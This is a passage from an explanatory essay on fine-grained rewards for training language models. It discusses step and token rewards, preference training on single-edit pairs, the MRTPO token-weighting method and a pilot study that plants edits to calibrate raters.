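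On the shopping task, the success rate was 76.6% with only an outcome reward, 82.0% with token rewards added and 89.1% with step rewards. On the puzzles, the rates were 85.9%, 89.1% and 93.0%. Each result comes from one training run. When the researchers repeated the step-reward method three times on the shopping task, it averaged 86.5% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so its lead over token rewards is probably real but may be smaller than 7 points.

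One likely reason is that errors in the rewards for individual tokens partly cancel when the rewards are added up over a step. Whole-response labels also allow reward to be shifted arbitrarily between tokens, but only shifts across a step's boundaries change its total. Sentences or claims may therefore work better as units than words, even when the fault is in a single word.

The paper also reports gains on open-ended social conversations, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use, but it misleadingly gives them as "14%" and "48%". The scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16.

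### Training on small edits and incomplete marks

Minimal pairs remove the need to choose the size of the local reward, but they can destabilise DPO. When CH-Wang and colleagues trained on pairs that differed by one edit, training broke down completely in some runs. The cause may be the effect seen earlier with "No" and "Never", in which the preferred response becomes less probable. The researchers therefore tried several other losses, and APO-down worked best for all the edited data. It controls how the chosen and rejected probabilities move as well as the gap between them. They also trained the model to imitate the final rewrites before the preference training.

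One of their comparisons is a good test of whether small edits are worth collecting. They trained two copies of the same model, one on 277 pairs of an original response and its complete rewrite, and the other on 277 pairs that differed by one edit. Human judges gave the first an Elo rating of 1612 and the second 1620, which corresponds to a 51% win rate for the second. An automatic judge reversed the order, with ratings of 1617 and 1602. The gain over ordinary comparisons therefore seems to come mainly from better text to learn from, rather than from isolating each change.

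Using only the first edit to each response worked less well, with a rating of 1525. These pairs were just as local, but their chosen responses still contained all the other disliked spans. The confidence intervals are wide because human judges made only 263 comparisons across all the models. On the current evidence, a team that can get one good rewrite per response has little reason to split it into several pairs.

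Unmarked text needs separate treatment. Wu and colleagues could reward a sentence with no marked error because their workers had checked every sentence for defined faults. Annotators who mark whatever they like or dislike may not have checked every sentence. Suppose 10% of sentences have a fault and annotators mark a fifth of the faulty ones. Then about 8% of the unmarked sentences are faulty, compared with 10% of all sentences, so the absence of a mark is hardly any evidence of quality.

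Training should treat unmarked text as unlabelled. Researchers can also pick a few unmarked sentences at random and ask directly whether anything is wrong with them. The answers would give an estimate of how much annotators miss, with far less work than checking everything.

### Sending each reward to its own tokens

Raters may dislike one phrase for its tone and another for a factual error. Adding the two penalties together before training would lose the distinction between them. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using a separate reward model for each kind of error, but they relied on PPO to assign credit to individual words.

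*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, a method for finding those words without asking raters to mark them. It applies when a program checks each requirement and the information the program uses can be written as text. For a database query, one check might cover the format, another whether the query runs, and another whether it returns the right result.

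The model first rereads its own response with the information for all the checks in the prompt, then again with the information for one check removed. If removing the reference query changes the model's prediction at a particular token, that token is probably relevant to whether the result is right. The relevance $q_{k,t}$ of token $t$ to reward $k$ is a measure of the difference between the two predictions, from 0 to 1. The token then receives the response's advantage for that reward multiplied by

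$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance in the response and $\beta$ is usually 0.5. A token five times as relevant as average gets a weight of 3, and an irrelevant one keeps a weight of 0.5. The weights average 1, so the method moves credit without changing the total.

In one example, a query uses "greater than or equal to 30" where the question calls for "greater than 30". MRTPO puts most of the penalty for the wrong result on that condition and gives the markers that enclose the answer credit for correct formatting.

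The experiments include a shuffled control, which most studies of token weights lack. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on database queries was 71.55% with equal weights and 73.15% with MRTPO. Shuffling MRTPO's weights among the tokens in each response reduced accuracy to 71.03%, so the gain depended on which tokens got which weights. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.56%, which suggests that separating the rewards also helped.

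MRTPO can sometimes locate an omission. When a response lacked required quotation marks, the relevance moved to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. But a length requirement doesn't apply to any one position, and Zhai and colleagues say that rewards for such requirements should stay uniform across tokens.

The experiments did not test human preferences. A rater's written reason, such as "this leaves out the side effects", could in principle replace the information a program provides, but that would depend on the reason being true and the model understanding it. Until somebody tests this, the results support treating clear requirements separately but provide little evidence about taste.

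### A pilot with planted edits

A team can test its questions before spending most of its budget by planting edits and seeing how raters respond. Suppose it takes 385 pairs of responses and prepares six versions of one response in each pair:

- the original
- a harmless rewording
- a version with a false date
- a version without an important caveat
- a version with a rude remark
- a version with its paragraphs in a confusing order

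The other response stays the same. Each version goes to a different rater, who chooses between that version and the other response.

This takes 2,310 choices. If the original wins 60% of the time and a kind of edit lowers that to 50%, 385 choices per version would be enough to detect the drop about 80% of the time. Detecting a 3-point drop would require more than 4,000 choices per version, so this pilot can find only fairly large effects.

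Other raters mark faults in 100 responses with each kind of edit, without knowing that the responses have been edited. These raters don't also choose between responses, because marking faults may change their choice. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to highlight spans before choosing, so a rater who had just highlighted five faults in a response may have judged it more harshly. At the speeds that study recorded, choosing would take about 269 hours and marking 63, together about a third of the 1,000-hour budget.

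The team would then compare how much each edit lowers the win rate with how often raters mark it. The harmless rewording shows how much either figure changes when an edit does no harm. Raters can't highlight a missing caveat, so the team would count them as finding that fault if they name what is missing.

If most markers find the false date but it has no detectable effect on choices, training on the marks would teach the model something that ordinary comparisons barely reward. Putting a response in a confusing order might instead make it lose many comparisons while the marks scatter over the text. A whole-response label is the better signal in that case. The drop in wins is a minimum estimate of how many choices an edit changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

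The drops can also help set the weights that researchers otherwise choose by hand. Under the Bradley–Terry model, going from a 60% to a 50% chance of winning lowers the score by 0.41, and going from 60% to 45% lowers it by 0.61. If rudeness causes the smaller drop and a confusing order causes the larger, the confusing order should be penalized about one and a half times as much as rudeness.
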